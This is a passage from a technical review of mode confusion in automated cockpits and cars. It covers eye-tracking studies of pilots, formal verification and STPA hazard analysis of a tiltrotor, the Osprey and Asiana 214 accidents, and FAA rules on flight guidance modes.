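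These results show that trained pilots do not know, or cannot use in time, rules that an analyst could easily include in a "correct" mental model. They do not show how often this happens on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods deliberately chose difficult situations. The go-around figure also does not distinguish pilots who never learned the 100-foot rule from those who knew it but were too busy to apply it. Rushby's method covers the first problem, but he conceded that it does not deal with the second.

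### Looking without noticing

A pilot with gaps in their mental model could still avoid trouble by reading the mode display. Sarter, Randall Mumaw of Boeing and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois studied whether pilots do this (Mumaw 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

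At three points in the flight, the researchers changed the mode display to show something that made no sense in the circumstances. Two of the false annunciations concerned the pitch mode and one the autothrottle. Sarter reports in a later review of research on pilots' eye movements, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024), that between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each false annunciation. Only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed that anything was wrong.

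The researchers had to infer this from the pilots' behaviour, so a pilot may have noticed and said nothing. But if a pilot sees an impossible mode and neither comments nor acts, a correct but unexpected mode probably wouldn't help.

Pilots often do not look at the mode annunciations when the mode changes. In the studies that Sarter reviewed, they spent as little as 4.7 per cent of the time looking at them, and in one study they never visually checked 40 per cent of mode changes. When they did look, they usually did so within 10 seconds of the change, and if they had not looked within 20 seconds, they tended to miss it altogether. In kill-the-capture, the captain had about 15 seconds between turning the wheel and passing 5,000 feet.

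A more noticeable display does not entirely solve this. Boeing's displays briefly show a green box around a new mode, yet in Boeing's own research, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), pilots failed to detect 30 to 40 per cent of these mode changes. Reading the display correctly is not always enough either. According to Javaux, when a 737 in vertical navigation mode levels off at an intermediate altitude, the pitch display reads "ALT HOLD" although vertical navigation is still engaged. The pilot has to work out the true mode from the autothrottle display beside it.

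Pilots who don't check a mode change aren't necessarily confused. They can notice the change from the corner of an eye, or they may correctly expect it and have no need to verify it. They also watch speed, altitude and attitude much more closely than modes, and remember them better. This supports Bass and colleagues' decision to add the aircraft's motion to their model. The drawback of following motion is that the aircraft may move as expected for some time after its mode has diverged from the one the pilot believes is active.

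A second pilot may miss the same things as the first. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot looked less at the attitude display and more at the navigation display, and the monitoring pilot did the same. A formal model that treats the two pilots as independent observers would therefore overestimate how much they see between them.

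These findings show that pilots can look straight at information and still fail to use it, which matters for several of the formal results. Rushby's forgetful pilot was safe because he looked at an indicator before every action and always understood it. The proof that different modes produce different annunciations and Degani and Heymann's calculation of what a display must show both establish only that the information is available.

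### Modes that the user holds in place

One way to avoid this is to let people feel which mode the system is in. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen and colleagues describe two experiments with a text editor that had one mode for inserting text and another for commands such as moving around the document. They counted a mode error whenever someone tried to type text in command mode or navigate in insert mode.

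In the first experiment, people changed modes with either the keyboard or a foot pedal, and with or without a visual signal of the current mode. Both the pedal and the visual signal reduced errors, but the pedal reduced them more and also made changing modes less mentally demanding.

The second experiment tested why by comparing two kinds of pedal. One kind latched, so a single press changed the mode and the user could take their foot away. The other kept the editor in insert mode only while the user held it down. Users had a clearer sense of the mode when they had to hold the pedal. Similarly, people often forget that Caps Lock is on but rarely forget that they are holding Shift.

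Sellen and colleagues concluded that users make fewer errors when they maintain a mode themselves than when the system maintains it. In Rushby's terms, holding down a pedal is like reading the indicator light continuously, without having to remember to look.

The finding is hard to apply to an autopilot, because a pilot can't hold down a pedal for a whole climb and the automation is meant to change modes without the pilot's help. The principle is more useful for brief modes that the operator chooses, such as temporarily overriding a safeguard.

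### Is biased perception a fault in the senses?

Belief and perception also affect each other. Mumaw argues that pilots' knowledge of the automation guides what they monitor. A pilot who has forgotten that the 737 can leave vertical speed mode by itself has no reason to check whether it has done so.

Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson objected to the formal methods on the grounds that what operators believe affects what they notice. As Bredereke and Lankenau summarise the objection, surprises arise because people look for signs that they are in the mode they expect, overlook signs that they are not, and have gaps in their knowledge of the task, as well as from mode errors and momentary slips of perception. If so, comparing a correct state machine with an incorrect one finds the disagreement but doesn't explain why it persists.

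Bredereke and Lankenau answer that their definition already covers biased perception. They place the bias in SENSE, the part of the model that turns events in the world into events the user perceives. A biased user's SENSE loses some events, and which ones depends on the current mode. They admit that such a SENSE would be hard to write down precisely, but do not think this matters, because designers should first fix the perception and then verify everything else.

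The reply is right that the definition has room for the problem, but it mostly renames the problem. What biased users overlook depends on the mode they believe is active, regardless of the machine's actual mode. Two pilots watching the same autopilot will miss different annunciations if they expect different modes. The definition, however, applies SENSE to the machine's behaviour, REQ, and compares the result with the mental model, REQM. To represent the bias, an analyst would have to make SENSE depend on REQM as well, and would need a rule for which events a user misses under each expectation. The definition does not supply that rule, which is what a psychologist would want to know.

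The reply also does not help in choosing between designs. Bredereke and Lankenau say that any imperfect SENSE will cause trouble. If pilots leave 40 per cent of mode changes unchecked, almost every cockpit has an imperfect SENSE, including the better ones. The advice to fix the perception first is sensible, but the fix is difficult, and Bredereke and Lankenau only suggest Hourizi and Johnson's own work as a starting point.

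The reply also barely addresses gaps in task knowledge. Other formal methods can represent the task, as Bolton and colleagues show with a model of a driver using cruise control. The driver sets the cruise control, speeds up to get ahead of a merging car, then sees a red light and takes a foot off the accelerator. The car slows only to the cruise speed and runs the light. Their search found this sequence from a description of the driver's goals and actions, without a separate mental model of the cruise control. But an analyst still has to know how drivers perform the task, including the steps they skip.

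### Testing the predictions on people

The most direct check on all these methods would be to test whether operators fall into the mode confusions that a search predicts. Bolton and colleagues' review, which covers work up to about 2012, describes no such experiment. Researchers had validated some related models, either by comparing people's actions in a working version of a formal model with the modelled task or by testing formal models of cognition experimentally. Neither kind of study shows that operators experience the predicted mode confusions.

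The review describes a study of an infusion pump, a machine that delivers medicine into a vein. A model checker found that pressing a certain key could replace the message showing that the pump was delivering the drug, which could create a hidden mode. But the model contained nothing about what nurses know or expect, so Bolton and colleagues caution that such a finding does not establish that confusion will occur.

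They suggest combining the two approaches. A formal search would find the rare conditions in which something might go wrong, and an experiment would test people in those conditions. This would save much simulator time. The formal model could also be rougher, because the experiments would determine whether each prediction was right.

To measure how good a method is, the experiment would also need situations in which the search predicts no trouble. Otherwise it could reveal false alarms but not confusions the search missed. Later work by Gelman, Feigh and Rushby used simulated pilots, so it does not establish whether the search raises false alarms or misses confusions in real ones.

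Data that could test Javaux's account may already exist. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found that airline pilots could explain some unexpected autopilot behaviours far better than others. If Javaux is right, the behaviours that pilots explained worst should be those that depend on the conditions they meet least often.

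## Mode confusion in Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA

In Leveson's method from the 1990s, the analyst searched only the specification of the automation. Her later method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers everyone and everything that gives commands in a system, including pilots, computers, manufacturers, commanders and regulators. The analyst works out which commands could be dangerous, then what could lead someone to give them, such as a false belief about the mode.

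Leveson widened the analysis because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In kill-the-capture, for example, the danger came from the interaction between the autopilot and the captain, and an engineer examining either one alone could easily have missed it. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson proposed a way of explaining accidents that looks beyond blame to all the contributing factors, including social and organisational ones. STPA applies the same thinking before an accident happens.

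Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in their STPA handbook. During a test, a Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and gave the command to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software had a rule to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. A search of the specification might have identified the substitution as an unintended side effect. But the rule was so dangerous because the pilot had been ordered to aim at a friendly aircraft, and the specification would not have mentioned that order.

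Older forms of hazard analysis also tend to miss cases like this one, in which nothing had failed. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and calculates their probability.

### The four steps, applied to a tiltrotor

A tiltrotor such as the V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, with its two rotors pointing up, then tilts them forward to fly like an airplane. The pilot's thrust lever mainly controls height when the rotors point up and speed when they point forward. Basnight (2025) applied STPA to an imagined tiltrotor in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised at MIT. The aircraft has an automatic function, called autopylon, that tilts the rotors to suit the airspeed.

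The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss means losing something that the people responsible for the system value, such as lives, the aircraft or the mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Basnight's hazards include the aircraft having too little lift and being too close to the ground or other objects.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of what each person or computer commands and what feedback they receive. On the tiltrotor, the pilot commands the flight control computer, which moves the rotors and the control surfaces. This step alone can raise useful questions. In an analysis of another automatic flight control system, Cummins (2024) asked at this stage whether the system would disengage a mode when the crew moved the controls.

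Bishop and colleagues tailored STPA to mode confusion. In their generic control structure, which Basnight reproduces, the human receives feedback both directly from the aircraft and through the automation. The automation updates its model from sensors, the human's commands and its own earlier commands. An analyst can use this structure to ask how each controller would learn of a mode change, and what would happen if the human's two sources of feedback conflicted. Bishop and colleagues used the Boeing 777 autopilot to show how an analyst can find inappropriate feedback and write requirements to prevent the confusion. The example does not measure how many confusions the method finds.

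The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands or missing commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Thomas (2018) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the pilot's command to engage autopylon, using Basnight's examples.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not engage autopylon when a landing has become impossible |
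| Given when it should not be | The pilot engages it when the aircraft is already too slow for it to start tilting the rotors |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot does not engage it before slowing to a speed at which the aircraft stalls and cannot recover |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot leaves it engaged after the flight plan has changed |

Each entry must include the situation, because engaging autopylon is usually safe. The analyst also records which hazard could result and turns the entry into a constraint, such as "the pilot must engage autopylon when breaking off a landing".

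In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. Using a technique by John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, the analyst looks for causes in different parts of the control loop. A controller may draw the wrong conclusion from correct feedback, or the feedback may be missing, late or wrong. A safe command may also change on its way to the aircraft, or the aircraft may respond to it unsafely. An operator's mode confusion normally belongs under one of the first two causes.

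Basnight's scenario for the first row of the table assumes that autopylon switches itself off at a hover. A pilot slows down to land, and the rotors tilt up automatically. When the aircraft reaches a hover, autopylon switches off and the display correctly shows that it is off. The pilot then has to break off the landing but believes autopylon is still on. The pilot expects the rotors to tilt forward, so uses the thrust lever to control speed. The rotors stay up, so the lever changes the aircraft's height instead, and the aircraft may lose lift or hit something.

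Basnight classifies this as confusion about a supervisory mode, because the pilot is wrong about who controls the rotors. (The thesis also adds display modes, which determine what information the operator sees, to the three kinds of mode in Leveson's 1997 paper.) The proposed remedies are to show clearly whether autopylon is armed or engaged and to change when it switches off. It could stay on until the pilot switches it off, or until sensors detect weight on the wheels.

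The wheel sensors would need their own analysis. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, touching down so softly that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The thrust reversers would not deploy, and when the pilots added engine power to brake harder, the aircraft accelerated forward and hit a highway embankment. A rule that removes one mode confusion can create another, as Leveson and Palmer's repair of the autopilot did.

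### Two Osprey accidents

Before analysing the imagined aircraft, Basnight re-examined two Osprey crashes using CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a related method for analysing past accidents. CAST examines what each controller did, what model of the situation it acted on, and why the people and organisations above it did not prevent the accident.

The first crash killed all four crew members near New River, North Carolina, on 11 December 2000. A bundle of wires had worn away a hydraulic line, which burst while the computer was tilting the rotors for landing. The reset button for the flight controls lit up, and the procedure in the manual was to press it when that happened. Each press made the computer flatten the rotor blades and change the thrust. Because the left rotor had lost some of its hydraulic power, the two rotors responded unevenly and the aircraft swung out of control.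 The pilots pressed the button nine times, believing that a reset would help. The aircraft hit the ground 30 seconds after the line burst.

Basnight found contributing causes throughout the control structure. Maintainers couldn't inspect the line without removing part of the aircraft's skin. The manufacturer had not flight-tested a reset combined with a hydraulic leak. Unit leaders had told maintainers to falsify the aircraft's readiness figures while Congress was considering funding. Investigators of a 1992 crash had criticised the instruction to press the button without understanding the fault, but the instruction stayed in the manual.

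In the other accident, in Morocco on 11 April 2012, no part failed. The crew had dropped off a group of Marines and wanted to avoid flying over people and vehicles on the way out. The copilot rose to 20 feet, turned away from the wind and immediately began tilting the rotors forward, with a tailwind of about 25 knots. The nose dropped, pulling the stick fully back did not raise it, and the aircraft crashed, killing two of the four crew members. The crew had believed that the computer would prevent any manoeuvre the aircraft could not perform. It protected the engines from excessive torque but did not limit how far the nose could drop. The copilot also did not know that tilting the rotors back up would have helped. Engineers later added a rule that linked the stick to the rotor angle at low speed.

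These are mode confusions only in a broad sense. At New River, the crew didn't know what a reset did, so even a perfect display of the current mode might not have stopped them from following the manual. In Morocco, the rotors were under manual control, and Basnight does not suggest that the crew thought otherwise, but they were wrong about how much protection the computer gave them in that mode. The analyses are better evidence for studying manuals, maintenance and training together with the automation than for any particular method of finding mode confusion.

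### False beliefs on both sides

Basnight's analysis of the imagined tiltrotor produced seven detailed scenarios, including the abandoned landing. Four others involve different false beliefs.

| Situation | False belief | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot tilts the aircraft to move sideways in a hover, then centres the stick | The pilot expects centring the stick to level the aircraft, as it does in a mode with more assistance. In the active mode, the aircraft keeps its tilt and drifts on | Show the drift on the display, and use a different hover page for each mode |
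| An engine fails during takeoff, and the computer removes the limit on the other engine's power | The pilot does not know that the limit has gone | Let only the pilot activate the emergency mode, or announce it clearly |
| The aircraft hovers in a strong headwind | The computer's model has the aircraft flying forward, so it tilts the rotors forward | Use an additional source of wind speed |
| One pilot arms autopylon, but the other pilot's flight director is in control | The first pilot expects autopylon to engage at 30 knots | Distinguish "armed" from "engaged", and keep the rotors at a safe angle even when autopylon is off |

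The headwind scenario extends mode confusion to the computer. The airspeed sensor works correctly, but in a hover it measures only the wind. Thomas (2020) describes a real crash with a similar cause. A tyre exploded and damaged the landing gear sensors, so the computer treated the aircraft as still in flight. It ignored the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. In the methods of Rushby and of Bredereke and Lankenau, the analyst checks the user's beliefs against the machine, and would have to model the outside world separately to find this kind of error.

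The scenario with two flight directors resembles the hidden mode that Joshi and colleagues found with a theorem prover, in which the other pilot's flight director affected the captain's display. Basnight found the problem by asking which pilot was in control, and says similar misunderstandings are common in military helicopters.

The thesis lists 13 design recommendations, some of which are alternatives to each other. Eight rely on a display or an alert, which is a weakness because pilots in the eye-tracking studies often missed mode changes that their displays showed correctly. The other five change what the aircraft does or what information the computer uses. For example, keeping the rotors at a safe angle at all times would protect a pilot who had not noticed that autopylon was off.

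### Adding knowledge of human behaviour

Analysts must know how people form false beliefs to write good scenarios. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that engineers often think they can find such problems without training because they are human themselves. Few engineering programmes require courses on human factors, and analysts without that knowledge may miss dangerous interactions.

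Harrington's remedy is scenario templates, based on human-factors research, that prompt the analyst to consider causes they might otherwise miss. Harrington demonstrates them in the thesis on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States. Harrington builds on Megan France's 2017 extension of STPA's treatment of the operator, and applies the same approach to managers and organisations. Thornberry had expanded the treatment of human controllers in 2014, in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*.

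Javaux's theory of how pilots simplify rules suggests such a prompt for mode confusion. An analyst could ask which conditions for a mode change nearly always hold, and so are easily forgotten, then write a scenario in which one of them does not hold. The scenario would still be a guess about a particular pilot, but it would have a psychological basis.

Human-factors specialists could also benefit from the combination. According to *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework*, their methods explain in detail what operators do but rarely connect it to the hazards of the whole system. STPA makes that connection by recording which hazard each unsafe command could cause.

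### Compared with an exhaustive search

Rushby's method could also find the confusion in the abandoned landing. The analyst would write one state machine for autopylon and another for the pilot's belief that it stays on until someone switches it off.

| Event | Autopylon | The pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot engages autopylon | On | On |
| The aircraft slows to a hover | Off | On |
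| The pilot breaks off the landing | Off, so the rotors stay up | On, so the rotors tilt forward |

A model checker would report the mismatch in the second row. If the designers then changed the rule and a new search found no mismatch, they would have a proof that the new design is consistent with this mental model. STPA gives no such proof, because an analyst who completes the tables has considered each listed command under four headings but may have left out situations or scenarios under any of them.

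In the thesis, for example, Basnight's table for the pilot's command to change the stick's control mode lists no cases where giving the command would be unsafe. But a pilot who changed the mode while drifting in a hover would also change what centring the stick does, which could lead to the confusion about drift described above. Another analyst might well have listed this case. A model checker would try the mode change at every point in the manoeuvre, provided the model included it.

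But STPA can start much earlier than the search, which needs an exact rule for when autopylon switches off. Basnight could assume a rule, see what might go wrong and recommend a different one. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting when a design is only a concept and adding detail as engineers make decisions, because changes become expensive later. Engineers could use STPA to decide what a system's modes should do, then use a model checker to test whether the finished specification matches those decisions.

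STPA also covers causes that do not fit easily into a state machine. In 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco after its crew failed to notice that the autothrottle was no longer controlling airspeed. The official list of contributing factors, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, includes inadequate documentation and training, poor communication between the pilots, weak supervision and fatigue. A model checker can compare the autothrottle's behaviour with the manual's description of it, but it cannot show why an airline's training was poor or why one pilot did not correct another.

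*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts present automation, where a human sets a goal and supervises, with teams of people and computers whose members agree on roles and pass authority to one another. STPA can represent these arrangements as commands and feedback between controllers. A state-machine model can also include several controllers, but the number of combined states grows quickly with each one.

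### Scale and agreement between analysts

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that engineers using STPA cannot list every unsafe control action, because the number of possible operating states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Harel also objects that STPA relies on assumptions made during design, which may no longer hold when the system is in use.

Leveson and Thomas deal with the problem of size by starting with a simple control structure and adding detail where it is needed. The tiltrotor study shows how much this can reduce the work. Basnight considered eight kinds of command under four headings each and found 29 unsafe control actions, without listing the aircraft's possible states. Researchers at MIT have also given STPA a mathematical structure, so that software can carry out parts of the analysis. But a short list may leave out situations that matter, and an analyst who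 tries to consider every situation again faces the exponential growth that Harel describes.

Harel's own solution is to check for disagreements while the system runs. Designers would define a limited number of operational scenarios, and the system would allow a command only if every component was in the mode the current scenario required. One of Harel's examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Replacing the battery in a GPS unit reset it to navigation mode and overwrote the target's coordinates with the unit's own. Such a check could have detected that the unit was no longer in a targeting mode. Harel accepts that the approach makes the analysis considerably more complex. Designers also still have to choose the scenarios in advance. If the system cannot match a situation to any of them, it switches to a safe mode, a mode change that the operator did not command.

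Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. They add that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA found its cause. The studies of kill-the-capture had no such blind tests, but the handbook gives no details or figures for these tests, and Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves.

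Basnight's own comparison is weaker. Basnight compares the tiltrotor analysis with a NASA study that used three older methods, and notes that the NASA results don't mention mode confusion. But the NASA study concerned a different aircraft, with four rotors on a tilting wing, and examined only the machinery that drives the rotors, so it could hardly have found confusion about autopylon. It does show how such methods can treat the crew. One entry assumes that pilots will respond correctly to a double gearbox failure and adds only that their workload will increase.

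None of these comparisons measures how much two analysts would agree if they applied STPA to the same system. The closest evidence comes from *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), which compares CAST with two similar methods and notes that little is known about how consistently analysts use them. Analysts may agree less when they use STPA, because they have to imagine accidents that have not happened, whereas analysts using CAST all start from the same accident.

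## Airliners and driver-assistance cars in service

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crew's actions and the automation's responses in enough detail to show which of the methods described so far could have found the problem.

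### Asiana flight 214, mode by mode

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who had started flying the 777 only three weeks earlier. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it.

An airliner can control its speed by changing its thrust or by raising or lowering its nose, and the 777's automation uses both methods. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a rate of descent, while the autothrottle, in its SPD mode, adjusts thrust to hold the speed. In flight level change speed mode (FLCH SPD), the autopilot uses the nose to hold the speed, and the autothrottle sets the thrust needed to reach the pilot's selected altitude. The autothrottle also has a HOLD mode, in which it leaves the thrust levers wherever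 the pilot puts them.

In *Mismanaged Descent*, Lacagnina (2014) describes how the automation moved through these modes during the approach. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The pilot set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing and climb away, and then selected FLCH SPD to descend faster. But the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down.

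| What the crew did | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What then controlled the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected vertical speed | Vertical speed | SPD | The autothrottle |
| Selected FLCH SPD | FLCH SPD | Adding thrust to climb | The autopilot |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers to idle | Off | HOLD | Only the pilot |
| Switched off both flight directors, but not at the same time | Off | HOLD | Only the pilot |

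The pilot told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would go back to controlling the speed after he moved the levers. He also expected it to "wake up" if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in HOLD mode.

The last row of the table shows a missed chance to restore automatic speed control. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, the autothrottle returns to SPD if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning one back on. This crew followed the practice, but one of the two was always on. If both had been off for a moment, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. The 777's manuals did not mention this autothrottle behaviour.

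At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots, but the aircraft was still slowing down, with its engines at idle. Rosenkrans (2015) reports in *Lasting Impact* that investigators estimated the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, too late for the aircraft to clear the seawall.

The crew had two misunderstandings. When the pilot selected FLCH SPD, he knew which mode he had chosen but had apparently forgotten that he had entered a target of 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. The second was mode confusion in the full sense, because his mental model did not include the effect of moving the levers in FLCH SPD. Other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the system in similar ways, which supports Rushby's view that a generic mental model is enough to expose many bad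 designs.

### Which searches would have found it

Five of Leveson's six categories apply to at least part of the accident, though one of them only loosely.

| Category | In the Asiana accident |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The FLCH SPD button starts a climb or a descent, depending on the selected altitude |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The autothrottle protects the aircraft from low speed in some modes but not in HOLD |
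| Indirect mode change | The autothrottle entered HOLD without a command to change mode, though in response to the pilot's hand |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The display showed HOLD, but no alert told the crew that nothing was controlling the speed |
| Operator authority limits | None |
| Unintended side effect | Pulling the levers to idle also ended automatic speed control |

The side effect was the most harmful. Butler and colleagues' search for indirect mode changes would have missed it, because they looked for mode changes with no crew input, and here the pilot had moved the levers. Joshi and colleagues' method of listing everything each input does would have found it. It would also have shown that the effect of one pilot's flight director switch depends on the other pilot's switch, the same kind of dependence they found in their own example.

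Rushby's comparison would also have found the mismatch. Suppose that in the mental model, some automatic system always controls the speed until a pilot switches the autothrottle off. The two machines agree in the first two rows of the table above and disagree in the third, so a model checker would print a trace of only three events. An analyst could have taken this mental model from Asiana's training material, which the NTSB judged inadequate.

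People knew about the problem before the accident. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, American and European regulators had warned Boeing about it. A test pilot had once watched the speed fall while waiting for the autothrottle to "wake up", and eventually had to add thrust by hand. After flights in the Boeing 787 in 2011, European regulators noted that the protection was missing in some modes and that pilots might see this as an inconsistency, although certification did not require the feature. An Asiana ground instructor called the problem an "anomaly" and had warned a class that included the accident pilot. Rosenkrans quotes an NTSB investigator who complained that the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

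Boeing would therefore have learned little new from a formal search. The search might have made the warning harder to dismiss by showing how few steps led to an aircraft with no speed control. Somebody would still have had to decide to change the design, and even after the accident the parties disagreed about whether it should change. AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* reports that Boeing strongly rejected the finding about the complexity of its systems. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up, and wanted an audible warning whenever it stopped doing so.

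Mode confusion also explains only part of the crash. The approach had gone wrong before the pilot selected FLCH SPD. When Boeing's test pilots tried to recover from the same position in a simulator, they could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana's rules allowed. The speed was on the display throughout, and a crew who had watched it could have added thrust without knowing about HOLD. The investigators attributed the poor monitoring to the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on the automation. The false belief made the other problems worse, because people look less often at something they think a machine is controlling.

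The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) that both a simpler design and better training could reduce this type of error. Most of the autothrottle recommendations in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the FAA concerned training. For example, the NTSB wanted 777 pilots to see a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect them from low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. Finally, it asked for a better low-speed alert, because the existing one was designed for cruising flight and came too late for an aircraft near the ground with its engines at idle.

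Training has limits as a remedy for mode confusion. In a 2012 study that one of the investigators cited, 60 per cent of pilots did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months, and the Asiana pilot had made only eight flights in the type.

### What aviation rules require

American and European regulators had been concerned about pilots' understanding of modes since the 1990s. A team set up by the FAA reported in 1996 on how crews work with automated cockpits. According to a document from EASA, the European regulator, the difficulties were not limited to any one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region.

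The main American rule on autopilot modes is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It requires manufacturers to design the system to minimise crew errors and confusion about its behaviour. The cockpit must show the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions and reversions. A switch's position does not count as showing the mode, because it shows only what the pilot asked for. The wording in force in June 2026 dated from 2006.

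The FAA explains how manufacturers can meet this rule in the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), and several of its recommendations correspond to problems in earlier sections:

| FAA recommendation | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Announce altitude capture, because the pilot's actions may have different effects during that short time | Kill-the-capture |
| Show armed and active modes in different places and colours | Armed ALT and active ALT CAP |
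| Make it obvious when a mode that the pilot selects fails to engage | Pressing the 737's altitude hold switch on the glideslope |
| Give enough detail for the crew to work out the consequences of their interaction with the system | The display that Degani and Heymann wanted to calculate |

The FAA also recommends an attention-getting feature, such as a flashing box, for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active. The Asiana aircraft highlighted its change to HOLD for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The FAA warns that an annunciation may not be enough, especially when the crew is busy. It asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change, and to add an alert if the consequences are serious enough. But it wants them to reserve sounds for special cases, because pilots would soon learn to ignore a chime that sounded at every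 mode change.

HOLD shows how hard it is to write such rules. The American regulation requires a caution to the crew when the autothrottle disengages. In HOLD, the 777's autothrottle has stopped controlling the speed, but it has changed mode without formally disengaging, so a manufacturer could argue that the requirement does not apply. The FAA's guidance comes closer to the problem. If a pilot overrides the autothrottle by moving the levers, it may either stay safely engaged or disengage, but a design that lets it disengage must prevent this from happening unintentionally and must alert the crew. The 777 entered service in 1995, long before either text.

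A broader rule, published in the eCFR, covers all cockpit equipment that the crew uses. It requires the equipment's behaviour, where it matters in operation, to be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* is the European version, in nearly the same words. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), is meant to reduce errors caused by the design and to help crews detect and manage the errors they still make.

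"Predictable" is close to what the formal methods test, but an analyst using a model checker has to specify who is predicting and from what information. The 777's autothrottle is predictable to someone who knows all its rules and can see both flight director switches, but it was unpredictable to a pilot who had only the manual. An analyst could check predictability for either person, and the two checks would give opposite results.

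The FAA accepts a combination of analysis and laboratory, simulator and flight tests as evidence that an autopilot complies. A manufacturer could include a formal search in the analysis, as Rockwell Collins might have done with its FCS 5000 results, but the guidance does not require one. Its example of a suitable analysis is cognitive task analysis, which studies what pilots have to know and decide at each step.

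Airlines can also reduce the risk through their procedures. The FAA's *AC 120-FPM* (2022), a draft circular for airlines and training centres, has an appendix on procedures for mode awareness. On the Asiana flight, the airline's procedures required the pilot to call out his selection of FLCH SPD, but he did not. A callout might have helped the instructor, who was busy with the flaps, notice the selection.

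### Modes in a car that assists its driver

Many cars can now steer and control their speed at the same time, and their drivers have far less training than the Asiana crew. The engineering standard SAE J3016 divides driving automation into levels. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2, it helps with both, but the driver must supervise it constantly. From level 3 up, the car can handle every situation it is designed for, and the driver may stop supervising while it does so.

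A car may move between these levels during a journey. If a level 2 car can no longer detect the lane markings, it may stop steering but continue to control its speed, which puts it at level 1. A driver who still feels the car speeding up and slowing down with the traffic may assume it is still steering too. As in an aircraft, the car's motion may not reveal the change at first, especially on a straight road.

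The driver may also believe that the car is in a mode that allows hands off the wheel, or one that needs no supervision, when it is not. From the outside, this looks the same as inattention or too much trust in the system. Suppose three drivers are reading their phones in level 2 cars:

| What the driver believes | The problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The car is in a mode that drives without supervision | Mode confusion | A clearer difference between the modes |
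| The car needs supervision, but it hardly ever makes a mistake | Over-trust | Better information about its limits |
| The car needs supervision, but one message will take only a second | Inattention | A camera that notices and a warning |

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a level 2 system, crashed fatally in Mountain View, California, after steering out of its lane towards a concrete barrier. It no longer had a car ahead of it, so it also sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour, towards the driver's set speed of 75. A search like Byrnes and Sturton's would flag that change from following traffic to holding a set speed as an indirect mode change. But federal investigators concluded that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on the system, so a clearer mode display would hardly have helped him.

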